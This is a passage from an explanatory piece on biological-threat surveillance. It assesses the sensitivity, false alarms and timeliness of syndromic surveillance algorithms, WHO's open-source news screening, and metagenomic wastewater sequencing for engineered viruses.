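The algorithms are meant to search metagenomic data (all the genetic material in a sample) for known, new and unknown threats. DHS argues that checking for a fixed list of targets is no longer enough when people can design biological threats on a computer. This is a fair criticism of BioWatch, which would miss any microbe outside its list. But BioWatch tested for only five agents and still raised about 160 false alarms, mostly because of bacteria that nobody had known to expect. An algorithm that searches for unknown threats will detect many more unexpected bacteria in ordinary city air, and will have to classify nearly all of them as harmless.

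## Disease surveillance that looks for unusual patterns

When BioWatch samplers tested positive in Houston and Denver, officials checked whether local hospitals had unusual numbers of sick people. In syndromic surveillance, health departments make that check every day. They count people with early, non-specific signs of illness, such as fever or a cough, and investigate when the count is higher than expected.

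The idea for this kind of surveillance came from a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, when a parasite in the water supply infected more than 400,000 people. Investigators later found that sales of over-the-counter diarrhoea medicines had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew about the outbreak. *Syndromic Surveillance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the theory that followed. People who fall ill stay away from work or school, buy medicine, ring a nurse hotline or go to an emergency department, often days before anyone diagnoses them, and each action leaves a record. After the attacks of 2001, health departments hurried to collect these records. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) reports that about 100 American sites had started a system by May 2003.

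### From patient records to an alarm

New York City has run one of these systems since 2001. Its health department described the system in detail in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017), which compared possible alarm rules. Every day 51 hospitals, which handle about 98% of the city's emergency visits, send in their records. Software looks for keywords in the stated reason for each visit, allowing for misspellings and negations such as "no fever", and assigns the visit to a syndrome such as diarrhoea or influenza-like illness.

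These counts vary widely for ordinary reasons. In 2010 and 2011 the city averaged 187 visits a day for influenza-like illness, with a range of 51 to 555. A fixed limit would therefore raise alarms all winter and miss most outbreaks in summer. The department needs an expected count for each day. One of its models estimates this from the previous 56 days, adjusting for the day of the week, holidays and the recent trend. The residual is the actual count minus the expected count. Dividing the residual by its usual standard deviation gives a standardised residual, so a value of 2 means the count was two standard deviations higher than expected.

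The simplest alarm rules look at one day at a time. A widely used one, called C2, compares a day's count with the average of seven earlier days and raises an alarm at three standard deviations. Such a rule can catch a sudden jump but easily misses a modest excess that lasts a week. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excesses:

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + Y(t) − k]

Here Y(t) is the standardised residual for day t, and k is an allowance subtracted each day so that small random excesses do not accumulate. Mathes and colleagues set k to 0.5. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a chosen limit. In an invented example, a hospital expects 100 patients a day with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 4:

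| Day | Patients | Y | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 115 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 113 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 118 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 116 | 1.6 | 4.9 (alarm) |

Every day was less than two standard deviations above normal, so a rule that required three would not have raised an alarm all week. Because S never falls below zero, a run of quiet days before an outbreak cannot offset the start of it. A limit of 2 would have raised the alarm on day 5, but it would also cause more false alarms from random runs of busy days.

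The space-time scan statistic uses both place and time, whereas a CUSUM on citywide totals ignores where patients live. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (Nordin, Goodman and colleagues, 2005) explains the method using cylinders standing on a map. The base of each cylinder is a circle covering one or more postcode areas, and its height is a period of one to three days. The software draws a great many overlapping cylinders, compares the number of patients in each with the expected number, and picks out the most unusual. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a cylinder that unusual anywhere on the map, and expresses this as a recurrence interval. If the alarm threshold is set at three months, a city with no outbreaks would get about four alarms a year.

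### Sensitivity, false alarms and timeliness

Using an air filter involves a tradeoff between missed threats and false alarms, and outbreak detection adds a third factor, delay. A department that analyses a week of data instead of a day's can reduce both missed threats and false alarms, but it may learn of an attack a week late.

Michael Stoto, then a statistician at the RAND Corporation, measured this trade-off in simulations he presented in 2002. He took daily counts of patients with flu-like illness from one hospital's emergency department, which saw about three such patients a day, and added 18 invented patients. In the "fast" outbreak, 3, 6 and then 9 of them arrived on successive days. In the "slow" outbreak, they were spread over nine days. He ran four detection algorithms on the combined counts.

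| Chance of detection | Outside the flu season | In the flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Fast outbreak, day 3 | Nearly 100% | 3–19% |
| Slow outbreak, day 9 | About 50% | Under 10% |

On the second day of the fast outbreak, when nine extra patients had already arrived, the chance of an alarm was about 50%. The three algorithms that combined several days of data did better on the slow outbreak than the one that used a single day, but they had only about a 20% chance of catching it by day 6. The winter results are poor because the threshold has to be high enough that flu alone doesn't set off the alarm.

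Stoto concluded in *Issues in Science and Technology* that a surveillance system may make a difference only for a narrow range of attack sizes. A small attack takes days to produce enough patients to trigger an alarm, and a huge one fills emergency departments so fast that staff would notice it without an algorithm.

### More streams, more alarms

Suppose a health department tracks ten syndromes at ten hospitals and tests each of the 100 data series every morning with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will get one false alarm a day on average. If the tests are independent, it will get at least one false alarm on 63% of mornings.

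Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem, and the usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. To cut the total to one false alarm every 100 days, the department would have to lower each test's false-positive rate to 0.01%. If the counts follow a bell curve, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations above normal. If the hospital in the CUSUM example judged each day separately, it would then take about 137 patients to trigger an alarm instead of about 123.

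False alarms also multiply across regions. Stoto imagined one system in each of America's roughly 3,000 counties, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% a day. A county official would see a false alarm about once in three years, which sounds tolerable, but a national agency receiving all the alarms would see three false ones every day. Each system might also analyse ten or more series, which would add more false alarms.

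Cities such as Boston and New York have pooled data from hospitals to reduce the number of statistical tests. Pooling works well for an outbreak that affects the whole city, but it can hide a local one. Suppose ten hospitals vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 patients. Their total then has a standard deviation of about 32. Ten extra patients at every hospital are one standard deviation at each but more than three in the total. Thirty extra patients at a single hospital, perhaps the one nearest a political convention, are three standard deviations there but less than one in the total. More elaborate algorithms try to combine the data streams without losing local outbreaks, but in simulations they helped only slightly.

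Another option is to watch for a rarer set of symptoms. Few patients have both a fever and a rash, as in early smallpox, so even a small cluster stands out. But a system tuned to fever and rash would miss anthrax. The scan statistic can also miss outbreaks, even of a rare disease. In *Simulation of Legionnaires’ disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA*, it found two larger simulated outbreaks, one within days and one within weeks, but missed a third that was small and grew slowly.

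### How the systems performed in evaluations

Health departments bought these systems before there was much evidence that they worked. In a 2004 systematic review, Bravata and colleagues searched 17,510 article citations and 8,088 websites and found 115 surveillance systems potentially useful against bioterrorism, including nine syndromic systems. Researchers had evaluated both sensitivity and specificity for only three of the 115. Bravata and colleagues warned that this lack of evidence might lead to worse decisions by people relying on such systems.

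The most encouraging test came from Bio-ALIRT, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Siegrist and Pavlin report in *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation* that research teams ran their algorithms on real medical records from five American metropolitan areas. A separate panel of doctors and epidemiologists had identified 15 natural outbreaks of respiratory or gastrointestinal illness and kept the dates secret. The organisers considered one false alert every two to six weeks acceptable. At a rate of one false alert every two weeks, the best algorithms detected all the outbreaks, often on the day the panel had set as the start.

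There are reasons to discount this result. The panel found its outbreaks by looking for unusual rises in the same records, with help from a simple anomaly detector, and nobody checked whether local health authorities thought there had been an outbreak. The test therefore measured how well algorithms agree with experts looking at the same data. The false-alert rate applied separately to each type of illness in each city. At one false alert every two weeks, ten such series could produce nearly 200 over the nine months of test data, compared with 15 outbreaks. The outbreaks were also natural, and some were broad seasonal waves, so patient numbers may not have risen as they would after an attack.

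The methods did badly in New York's own test, which was much harder. Mathes and colleagues inserted 300 artificial outbreaks, one at a time, into two years of real citywide counts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best of six methods detected 19% of them, and the CUSUM detected fewer than 2%. Precision was below 7% for every method, including those that searched by location. Most of the outbreaks were small. The average one added six diarrhoea cases a day to a count that averaged 144 and had a standard deviation of 42. Any method would probably struggle to find six extra patients a day in that much variation. But an attack might look much the same in its first days, or if it infected only a few hundred people.

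Even a CUSUM does well when the attack is large enough. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax near Norfolk, Virginia, which infected between 15,000 and 49,000 people on average, depending on the amount released. It compared when a CUSUM applied to clinic visits for respiratory illness would detect the outbreak with when a laboratory would find anthrax in a patient's blood.

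| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected at all | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Outbreaks detected before a clinical diagnosis | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

The stricter threshold had little effect on sensitivity, especially for the largest release, but it more than halved the share of outbreaks that the system detected first. Sensitivity alone would not have shown most of this loss. A day's warning is valuable, since Buckeridge and colleagues note that delaying treatment by one day after an anthrax release can cause thousands of deaths. But a city that suffered such an attack once a century would investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real one, and would have a slightly better than even chance of learning of the attack before doctors did. Some health departments wait a day for a second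 alarm before they act, which could eliminate the whole gain.

Nordin and colleagues tested a system already in operation at 20 clinics with about 250,000 patients, or 9% of the population of Minneapolis–St Paul. They simulated anthrax releases into the ventilation of the Mall of America, a huge shopping centre nearby. The scan statistic was set to allow about four false alarms a year. When 40% of the people in the mall became infected, it made its first detections on day 2, but it had caught only a quarter of the 1,000 simulated attacks by day 6, three-quarters by day 7 and all of them by day 8.

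At a 20% infection rate, the setting that allowed a false alarm every three months caught 926 of the 1,000 attacks. A stricter setting, with a false alarm every two years, caught 845. Accepting eight times as many false alarms therefore raised detection by eight percentage points. At a 4% infection rate, the two settings caught 57 and 7 attacks, respectively. Based on the mall's own attendance figures, 4% would be about 5,000 infected people, most of whom would never visit one of the 20 clinics.

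Detection also depended on the season and the day of the week. At a 16% infection rate, the system caught 87% of summer releases and 53% of winter ones. It caught every Sunday release but only 35% of Tuesday releases, because of when the peak in visits fell. Only four of the clinics opened at weekends, so the background was lower then and extra patients stood out. A single sensitivity figure for such a system would average over very different situations. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* weights ROC curves by lives and costs, which a sensitivity figure also leaves out.

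### Why a doctor may notice first

A doctor can detect an anthrax attack from a single patient, before enough people are ill for an algorithm to detect it. Incubation periods vary, so a few people may be in hospital while most of the others who inhaled anthrax on the same day still feel well. Hospitals routinely take blood cultures from patients with a high fever and severe breathing trouble, and anthrax grows readily in them, so someone may identify it within a day without having suspected it. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is enormous for a positive culture and small for a rise in coughs.

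Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues looked at the 11 people who developed inhalational anthrax in 2001. Laboratories had a presumptive diagnosis for eight of them within about a day of taking a culture. The other three had already received antibiotics, which can stop the bacteria growing in the sample. Only four of the 11 saw a doctor early enough to be sent home. They went into hospital one to three days later, so a surveillance system would have had only that long to work. The four had received three different diagnoses between them, so software might have counted them under different syndromes.

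*Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks* (Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer, 2005) applied the same reasoning to the Mall of America simulation. If 15% of visitors and workers were infected, about 19,000 people would fall ill, more than 100 of them on the second day. A hospital could diagnose at least one case by day 4. The surveillance system would have only a 20% chance of raising an alarm by then, and a 50% chance by day 5.

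The doctor's advantage over surveillance algorithms depends on the disease. The bacterium that causes tularemia grows slowly and may take five days to appear in a routine blood culture, if it appears at all. An aerosol attack with tularemia would make many people severely ill within a few days of each other, and algorithms are best at detecting sharp rises like this. The anthrax simulations may therefore understate how well syndromic surveillance could detect other agents.

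An alarm based on counts is also harder to act on than a diagnosis. If a hospital sees 55 patients with flu-like illness when it expected 50, nobody can tell which five are extra, so investigators have to look into all 55. They may find that flu season has started early. A rise in medicine sales may only mean that pharmacies were running a promotion.

### Following outbreaks that are already known

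The people who build these systems largely concede that early warning is not the main benefit. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped to create ESSENCE, one of the main American systems. In *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance* (2008), they write that early detections happen but are rare, and that even users who had made one did not regard early detection as the main justification for the system. The everyday benefit is "situational awareness", which means knowing how much illness there is, where it is and whether it is rising.

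Health departments have used these systems to follow seasonal flu, look for illness caused by extreme heat or poor air quality, and monitor people displaced by Hurricane Katrina in 2005. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, officials used a manual version to look for more cases after learning of the first ones. Burkom and colleagues add that staff who use a system every week for ordinary illness will be able to operate it in a crisis.

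Disease surveillance is easier to defend as a way to detect flu than terrorism, because flu arrives every year and an alarm that means "flu has probably started" is often right. An official who already knows about an outbreak also does not need the system to prove that there is one. Precision for terrorism remains very low. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, a CDC working group's 2004 guidance, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues say that the predictive value of an alarm will stay "near zero" as long as terrorism is extremely unlikely. They accept some alarms that terrorism did not cause as a necessary part of the work.

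Under the framework, departments should measure the delay at each step between exposure and response, and record every alarm, what staff did about it and what it cost. They should also record how they discovered each known outbreak, including those the system missed. Without this last record, a department could count the outbreaks its system detected without learning that doctors had usually reported them by phone first.

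Some officials value the systems for reassurance, because a day without alarms suggests that nothing is wrong. Under the framework, this reasoning holds only if the system could have detected the outbreak in question. The Minneapolis system missed at least 94% of simulated attacks at the 4% infection rate, so the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence about whether an attack of that size had happened.

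### Software that reads the news

Many countries have no daily feed of hospital records, but almost all have newspapers, radio stations and social media. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), an initiative whose software gathers public reports from around the world and helps analysts find signs of outbreaks. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The EIOS newsletter describes a second version of the software, officially launched in October 2025, that adds artificial intelligence, new data sources and a better multilingual interface.

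Disease surveillance collects an enormous amount of material compared with the number of outbreaks. *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence* (Fitzner, 2025) gives WHO's monthly totals: 9 million pieces of information retrieved, 60,000 signals scanned, about 1,000 judged relevant, 40 events highlighted and 35 new events verified. This works out to one verified event for about every 257,000 pieces of information.

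WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) now publishes similar counts. The figures below come from its issues for one week in June and, as WHO and WHO reported later, two in August:

| Week in 2026 | Raw signals | Selected for assessment | Escalated | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | about 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 10–16 August | 627,661 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| 17–23 August | 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 |

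Over the three weeks, there was one verified event for about every 237,000 raw signals. This is close to the 2025 ratio, but that is probably a coincidence, because the two sets of figures divide the process differently. At the 2026 rate, WHO would scan more than 2.5 million raw signals a month rather than 60,000.

A raw signal is a case to examine, closer to an air filter than to a BAR. Most are presumably irrelevant or repeat the same news, so the rejected signals should not all be counted as false alarms. The nearest thing to an alarm is a signal selected for assessment. Eight verified events from 87 such signals would be a precision of about 9%. That is only a rough guide, since verification can take longer than a week and a signal may concern a real outbreak that WHO already knows about.

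Even so, 20 to 36 assessments a week is a manageable workload, and 600,000 would not be. WHO can keep the workload manageable because rejecting an irrelevant article takes little effort, whereas BioWatch officials had to hold conference calls and sometimes collect new samples. The base rate is also far higher than for attacks, because the events on WHO's lists are mostly natural outbreaks of diseases such as cholera, measles and dengue, and some occur every week. South Korea's disease agency had a much higher yield when it used the system from June to October 2023. It screened nearly 100,000 articles and detected 425 events, most often dengue and mpox, according to a newsletter from EIOS.

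The weekly counts do not separate signals that software rejected from those that people rejected, so they cannot show how much the AI functions have helped. They also omit outbreaks that the screening missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity from them. This omission matters most for an unfamiliar disease, because the first reports may not contain a name that an analyst or program would recognise. WHO's list for the June week did include one such entry, from Africa, under the heading "Not yet diagnosed disease".

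## Sequencing wastewater to find new or engineered viruses

Someone who catches a new virus may not see a doctor for days, if at all, but many viruses enter the sewers in the meantime. Scientists first identified poliovirus in sewage in 1939, and health agencies around the world now test wastewater for diseases such as flu and COVID-19. Many of these agencies use PCR, so like BioWatch they detect only the pathogens they test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a new or engineered virus.

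A device at a treatment plant typically collects sewage over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the viruses and extracts the genetic material. A sequencing machine then reads each fragment from both ends, producing a read pair. Each pair covers only about 200 bases, the letters of the genetic code, whereas a coronavirus genome has about 30,000. Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that roughly one in 10,000 sequences from American sewage comes from human viruses. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the pipes. A laboratory therefore has to read billions of fragments to find a rare virus, and the software can misjudge any of them.

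### Plague and anthrax on the New York subway

A study of the New York subway showed how badly such a judgement can go wrong. Afshinnekoo, Mason and colleagues (2015) sequenced DNA swabbed from surfaces across the system and reported in *Geospatial Resolution of Human and Bacterial Diversity with City-Scale Metagenomics* that some of it came from the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. The finding made headlines. Scientists from the city's health department and the CDC replied with a letter, *Lack of Evidence for Plague or Anthrax on the New York City Subway*. Within months the researchers corrected their paper and conceded that they had no strong evidence of either bacterium.

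The anthrax bacterium has close relatives that are common in soil and share most of its DNA. A short read from a shared stretch matches both equally well. Nearly half the DNA in the study matched no known organism, so the databases evidently lacked much of what lives on a subway. When the true source of a read is missing from the database, software may assign the read to the closest relative listed there. Harmless relatives of *Francisella* caused the same problem for BioWatch. Sequencing offers a better check than a PCR test for a few chosen stretches. If the plague bacterium is on a handrail, enough sequencing should produce reads that match all over its genome, including the parts its relatives lack.

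The base rate should also have raised doubts. The lack of reported cases in New York was better evidence that the pathogens had been misidentified than that they were a normal part of city life, which was the original paper's interpretation.

### Two ways to raise an alarm

A programme for finding unknown threats can't rely on a match to a known pathogen. It can look for a suspicious feature in the sequence itself, or for a sequence that becomes steadily more common.

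The Nucleic Acid Observatory uses the first method to look for engineered viruses. The group began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now part of the nonprofit SecureBio, which renamed it SecureBio Detection in March 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a virus leaves places in the genome where the original sequence stops and something else begins. To find these places, the group's software flags reads that match a virus known to infect humans and then stop matching. The group calls this chimera detection.

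Growth detection software counts how often each sequence appears from week to week and flags those that increase exponentially, as a spreading infection would. It could reveal a natural virus as well as an engineered one, because it doesn't depend on where the virus came from. But it needs a series of samples, and many sequences that pose no catastrophic threat also increase, as those from flu do every winter.

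*NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the Nucleic Acid Observatory tried a version that needs no database on 84 billion read pairs from a single city. It correctly identified growing sequences and organisms, but there were so many that the next step, piecing the short sequences together into longer ones, became unmanageable. The group turned to methods it expected to have working sooner. Health departments have the same multiple-testing problem when they track 100 series of patient counts, but a sewage sample contains far more series. Software that tested a billion short sequences with a false-positive rate of one in a million would flag about 1,000 by chance, in addition to those that really were growing.

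### Fourteen alerts from 35 billion read pairs

The Nucleic Acid Observatory published a trial of its chimera detector in June 2024. A laboratory at the University of Missouri had sequenced municipal wastewater collected between December 2023 and April 2024, producing 35 billion read pairs. The detector raised 14 alerts for a person to review.

Eight of the alerts came from fragments of common gut viruses joined to fragments of bacterial RNA. Sequencing can produce such joined fragments even when no organism in the sewer contains them. Another five came from gaps in the databases that the software uses to rule out harmless sequences. The last came from a real piece of genetic engineering, a lentiviral vector, which laboratories make from parts of HIV to insert genes into cells. The vector was harmless and probably a contaminant from a laboratory.

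As with BioWatch, the precision depends on what counts as a correct alert. It was 7% for detecting engineered viruses (one of 14 alerts) and zero for detecting threats. Here the developers made the distinction themselves, counting the vector as a correct flag but a benign one.

The detector raised so few alerts because it ignored any suspicious join that it had seen only once. Fragments that stick together at random rarely do so twice at exactly the same point, whereas every copy of an engineered virus has the same join in the same place. The group also tried other thresholds:

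| Sightings required | Alerts | Causes | Precision for "engineered" | Precision for "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 12,000 | Not individually reviewed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | 14 | 8 joined fragments, 5 database gaps, 1 vector | 1 in 14 | 0 in 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 database gaps, 1 vector | 1 in 4 | 0 in 4 |

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, 12,000 flags would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Requiring a second sighting removed more than 99.8% of the flags and cut the review time to an afternoon. It also roughly doubled the sequencing needed to catch a given virus, which is a modest drawback given how many flags it removed.

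Requiring a third sighting helped much less. It eliminated all eight joined fragments but only two of the five database gaps. An organism missing from the database is really in the sewage, so its sequence will keep turning up however many sightings the operator requires. Removing those alerts would take a better database, because a higher threshold mostly delays them. The vector was not a threat, so the improvement in precision from one in 14 to one in four did not raise the share of alerts that were real threats, which is the measure that matters to a health department.

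A second laboratory, at the University of California, Irvine, supplied another 25 billion read pairs. The same detector raised 64 alerts on them, more than six times as many per read pair as on the Missouri data. The group found this slightly too many to review by hand. Spot checks suggested that a large fraction came from a different kind of sequencing artefact, in which reads switch strand and direction partway through. The false-positive rate differed between the laboratories even though the software and the type of sample were the same.

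### The simulation and the sewer

The group had also tested the detector on simulated data. For each of 35 viruses that infect humans, the group generated 1,000 engineered genomes with a random stretch of sequence inserted. It then simulated 100,000 read pairs per virus from the engineered genomes and 100,000 from unmodified ones. The detector flagged 1.2% of the reads from engineered genomes and 0.003% of those from unmodified genomes.

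The 1.2% is low because most fragments of a modified genome don't contain the join, and no detector of this kind could flag a fragment without it. A virus leaves many fragments in a sample, though, and the detector needs only two that show the same join. The likelihood ratio for a single read is 1.2% divided by 0.003%, or 400.

That ratio does not carry over to real sewage. If one in 10,000 of the 35 billion Missouri read pairs came from human viruses, there were about 3.5 million such reads. At the simulated false-positive rate of 0.003%, about 105 of them would have been flagged on first sighting. The actual number flagged was about 12,000, more than a hundred times higher. This estimate is rough, but the reason for the gap is fairly clear. The simulated controls contained ordinary reading errors but were otherwise clean copies of known viruses. They included no viral fragments stuck to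 bacterial ones and no organisms missing from the databases, which together caused all 13 false positives in the trial.

### From a trial to a network

Wastewater sequencing has since grown far beyond the trial. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories that includes SecureBio and the Missouri group. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people in nine states. This produced 1.2 trillion read pairs, the largest public dataset of its kind. The counts of the COVID-19 virus, influenza A and the respiratory virus RSV follow the trends in clinical data and in targeted wastewater tests, which is good evidence that the method measures real infections when a virus is common.

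England is trying something similar. Its health security agency's PRISM programme covers about 25 million people, according to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026). PRISM tests for a list of viruses such as norovirus and flu, and is also trying a less targeted approach that needs no list. The agency plans to check the data against other technologies before using it more widely.

By July 2025, the chimera detector had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads for human review. The Nucleic Acid Observatory classified 43 of them as "benign positives", meaning correctly flagged sequences that posed no hazard. The rest were false positives. Precision was about 10% for detecting engineered sequences, close to the 7% in the trial, and still zero for detecting threats. Applying the rule used for BioWatch's alarms to 413 alerts without a threat puts the chance that the next alert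 is a real threat below about 0.7%. Several alerts may share a cause, which makes this limit less certain.

The flag rate was one alert per 2.2 billion read pairs, close to the trial's one per 2.5 billion, but the volume of data had grown. CASPER's two main laboratories sequenced 487 billion read pairs in the second quarter of 2025, or about 37 billion a week. At the same flag rate, that volume would produce about 17 alerts a week, and an expert would have to review each one.

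In a March 2026 update, SecureBio wrote that the growing number of flags had threatened to overwhelm its reviewers. It now gives each flagged sequence to advanced AI models, along with background information, a tool for searching genetic databases and written criteria for judging it. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. At that rate, seventeen alerts a week would become three or four. But the models are now part of the detector, so the system's sensitivity depends on how rarely they dismiss a real threat.

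### Harmless engineering

Better software and fuller databases should eventually remove most of the 370 false matches, but even a perfect detector of engineered viruses would have raised the 43 benign positives. Biologists engineer viruses every day for research, vaccines and gene therapy, and some of that material reaches the samples. Because this work is far more common than attacks, even certainty that a virus was engineered is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

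Some of the material does arrive through the sewers, as when the detector flagged cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, joined to an artificial sequence. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* traces it to vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. This is close to the best result a harmless alarm can give, because the system detected an engineered human virus in a city's sewage and investigators found a plausible source.

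More often the source is the laboratory that processes the samples. Most of the 43 were contamination, mainly from viral vectors that the Missouri laboratory used in other work. In another case, the detector flagged a piece of SARS-CoV-2 joined to a synthetic sequence. Out of context, that would be among the most alarming results the system could produce, but the laboratory turned out to be working with both SARS-CoV-2 and a matching plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

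Other sequencing programmes get the same kind of alarm. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) review a programme that their company, Biobot, ran with two laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine during the 2026 football World Cup. The partners sequenced 579 samples from 14 sites over ten weeks, using probes for more than 3,000 viruses. They identified 133 viral species relevant to human health and no Ebola or similarly dangerous virus, but rubella appeared at one site only. Its concentration stayed flat, whereas an outbreak would be expected to grow or fade, and its sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory vectors. A quick online search found a facility in the area that makes rubella antibodies and viral proteins. Biobot concluded that the facility was the most likely source, though it had no validated PCR test for rubella in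 wastewater to confirm this.

Vaccinated people can also set off an alarm. In November 2025, CASPER detected mumps downstream of an international airport. The virus exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so SecureBio inferred that somebody had been vaccinated shortly before flying in. It did not closely match circulating strains or the vaccine used in the United States, which might have suggested something new.

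Laboratory material can distort routine measurements too. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much HIV reaches sewage. They warned that their figures might be too high, because they could not rule out that some of what they counted as HIV was laboratory vectors made from the virus.

### Following up a flagged read

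Reviewers quickly dismissed most of the alerts in the original trial, but some reads are too short to judge. A read of two hundred bases can show that a virus is joined to another sequence without revealing what that sequence is or does. Reconstructing the whole genome from overlapping reads could resolve this, but doing so for every organism in hundreds of billions of read pairs would take an enormous amount of computing and might still miss the rare sequence that raised the alarm.

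Fields (2025), in *Outward Assembly*, describes a cheaper method that reconstructs only the part around the suspicious join:

1. The software starts from a short "seed" sequence that spans the join.
2. It searches the data for other reads that share a short stretch with the seed.
3. It assembles those reads into a longer sequence, and keeps the result if it contains the seed.
4. It repeats the search with the longer sequence, until the sequence stops growing or the software reaches a set number of rounds.

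Each round searches with more sequence than the last, so it can find reads that the last one could not. Assembly programs commonly ignore any stretch covered by fewer than three reads, because it may be an error, but a newly arrived virus may have only one read covering some parts of its genome. Fields's software therefore tries strict settings first and loosens them when the sequence stops growing. In a test on a sample with a known engineered virus added, the software recovered enough sequence to show which gene had been inserted into which virus.

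The SARS-CoV-2 alarm was a useful trial of the method because the investigators later learned what the synthetic half was. *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction* (Fields, 2025) reports that the software searched 22 billion read pairs in 113 minutes for about $19. The first result, ready after half an hour, matched 462 bases of the laboratory's plasmid perfectly. The second round extended the match to 959 bases with 99.4% agreement.

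A wider search through 171 billion read pairs found the join in only nine distinct read pairs, all from the handful of samples where it had first appeared. We would expect this pattern if a little material had contaminated a few samples. The relevant factor turned out to be the laboratory that had handled the samples rather than the cities they came from.

An analyst can identify a suspicious sequence for about the price of a taxi ride. BioWatch officials had no equivalent and sometimes had to send people out to collect soil and water. But the software could not have explained where the sequence came from. The investigators knew its origin because they could ask the laboratory what it had been working on, which is harder when the source is somewhere in a city of a million people.

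### How many people would be infected first

A system with few false alarms still has to detect a pandemic in time. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated in 2024 that its detector would raise an alarm when about 0.2% of people in the monitored area had been infected, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. The Observatory assumed that an engineered virus would reach sewage in the same quantities as SARS-CoV-2.

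If 1% of people catch the virus in a week, an estimated one read in 7.7 million would come from it. A weekly run of the largest sequencing machine yields 25 billion read pairs, so about 3,250 would come from the virus. The detector flags 1.2% of engineered reads, which leaves 39. It needs only two sightings to raise an alarm, so it could do so when the virus was much rarer. The group simulated a growing epidemic and required the two sightings to come from different samples. The median alarm came with 0.2% of people infected, and in nine runs out of ten it came by 0.5%. Such a system would cost about $1.5 million a year. A smaller weekly run would cost 40% less but would double the median to 0.4%.

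The figure of one read in 7.7 million came from a single Californian study and is probably optimistic. Grimm and colleagues compared three American studies that had sequenced RNA from sewage. After they adjusted for how many people were infected at the time, the share of reads from SARS-CoV-2 ranged from about one in 4 million to one in 2.6 billion. At the lowest share, the weekly run would yield about ten viral reads, of which the detector would flag an average of about 0.1. Differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods probably explain much of the range.

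These differences greatly affect cost. Grimm and colleagues calculated what one site would spend each year to collect 100 reads from a virus by the time a given share of people had been infected. This is easier than finding an engineered join, because any read from the virus counts.

| Virus and method | Detection by 1% infected | Detection by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
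| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with a capture panel | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to find because it spreads through faeces. A capture panel, a set of probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing, makes those viruses far cheaper to find but loses some of the breadth that justified metagenomic sequencing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory later found that wastewater sequencing is less sensitive to common cold viruses than to SARS-CoV-2, so the 0.2% estimate may also be too favourable for other respiratory viruses.

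CASPER once found measles in an area of more than a million people with only one known case, and by March 2026 it had detected the disease 21 times. SecureBio cautions that these detections don't establish the system's sensitivity, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed in monitored areas. The fastest detection took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying a local health partner. If infections double every week, the number of people infected would double during that time.

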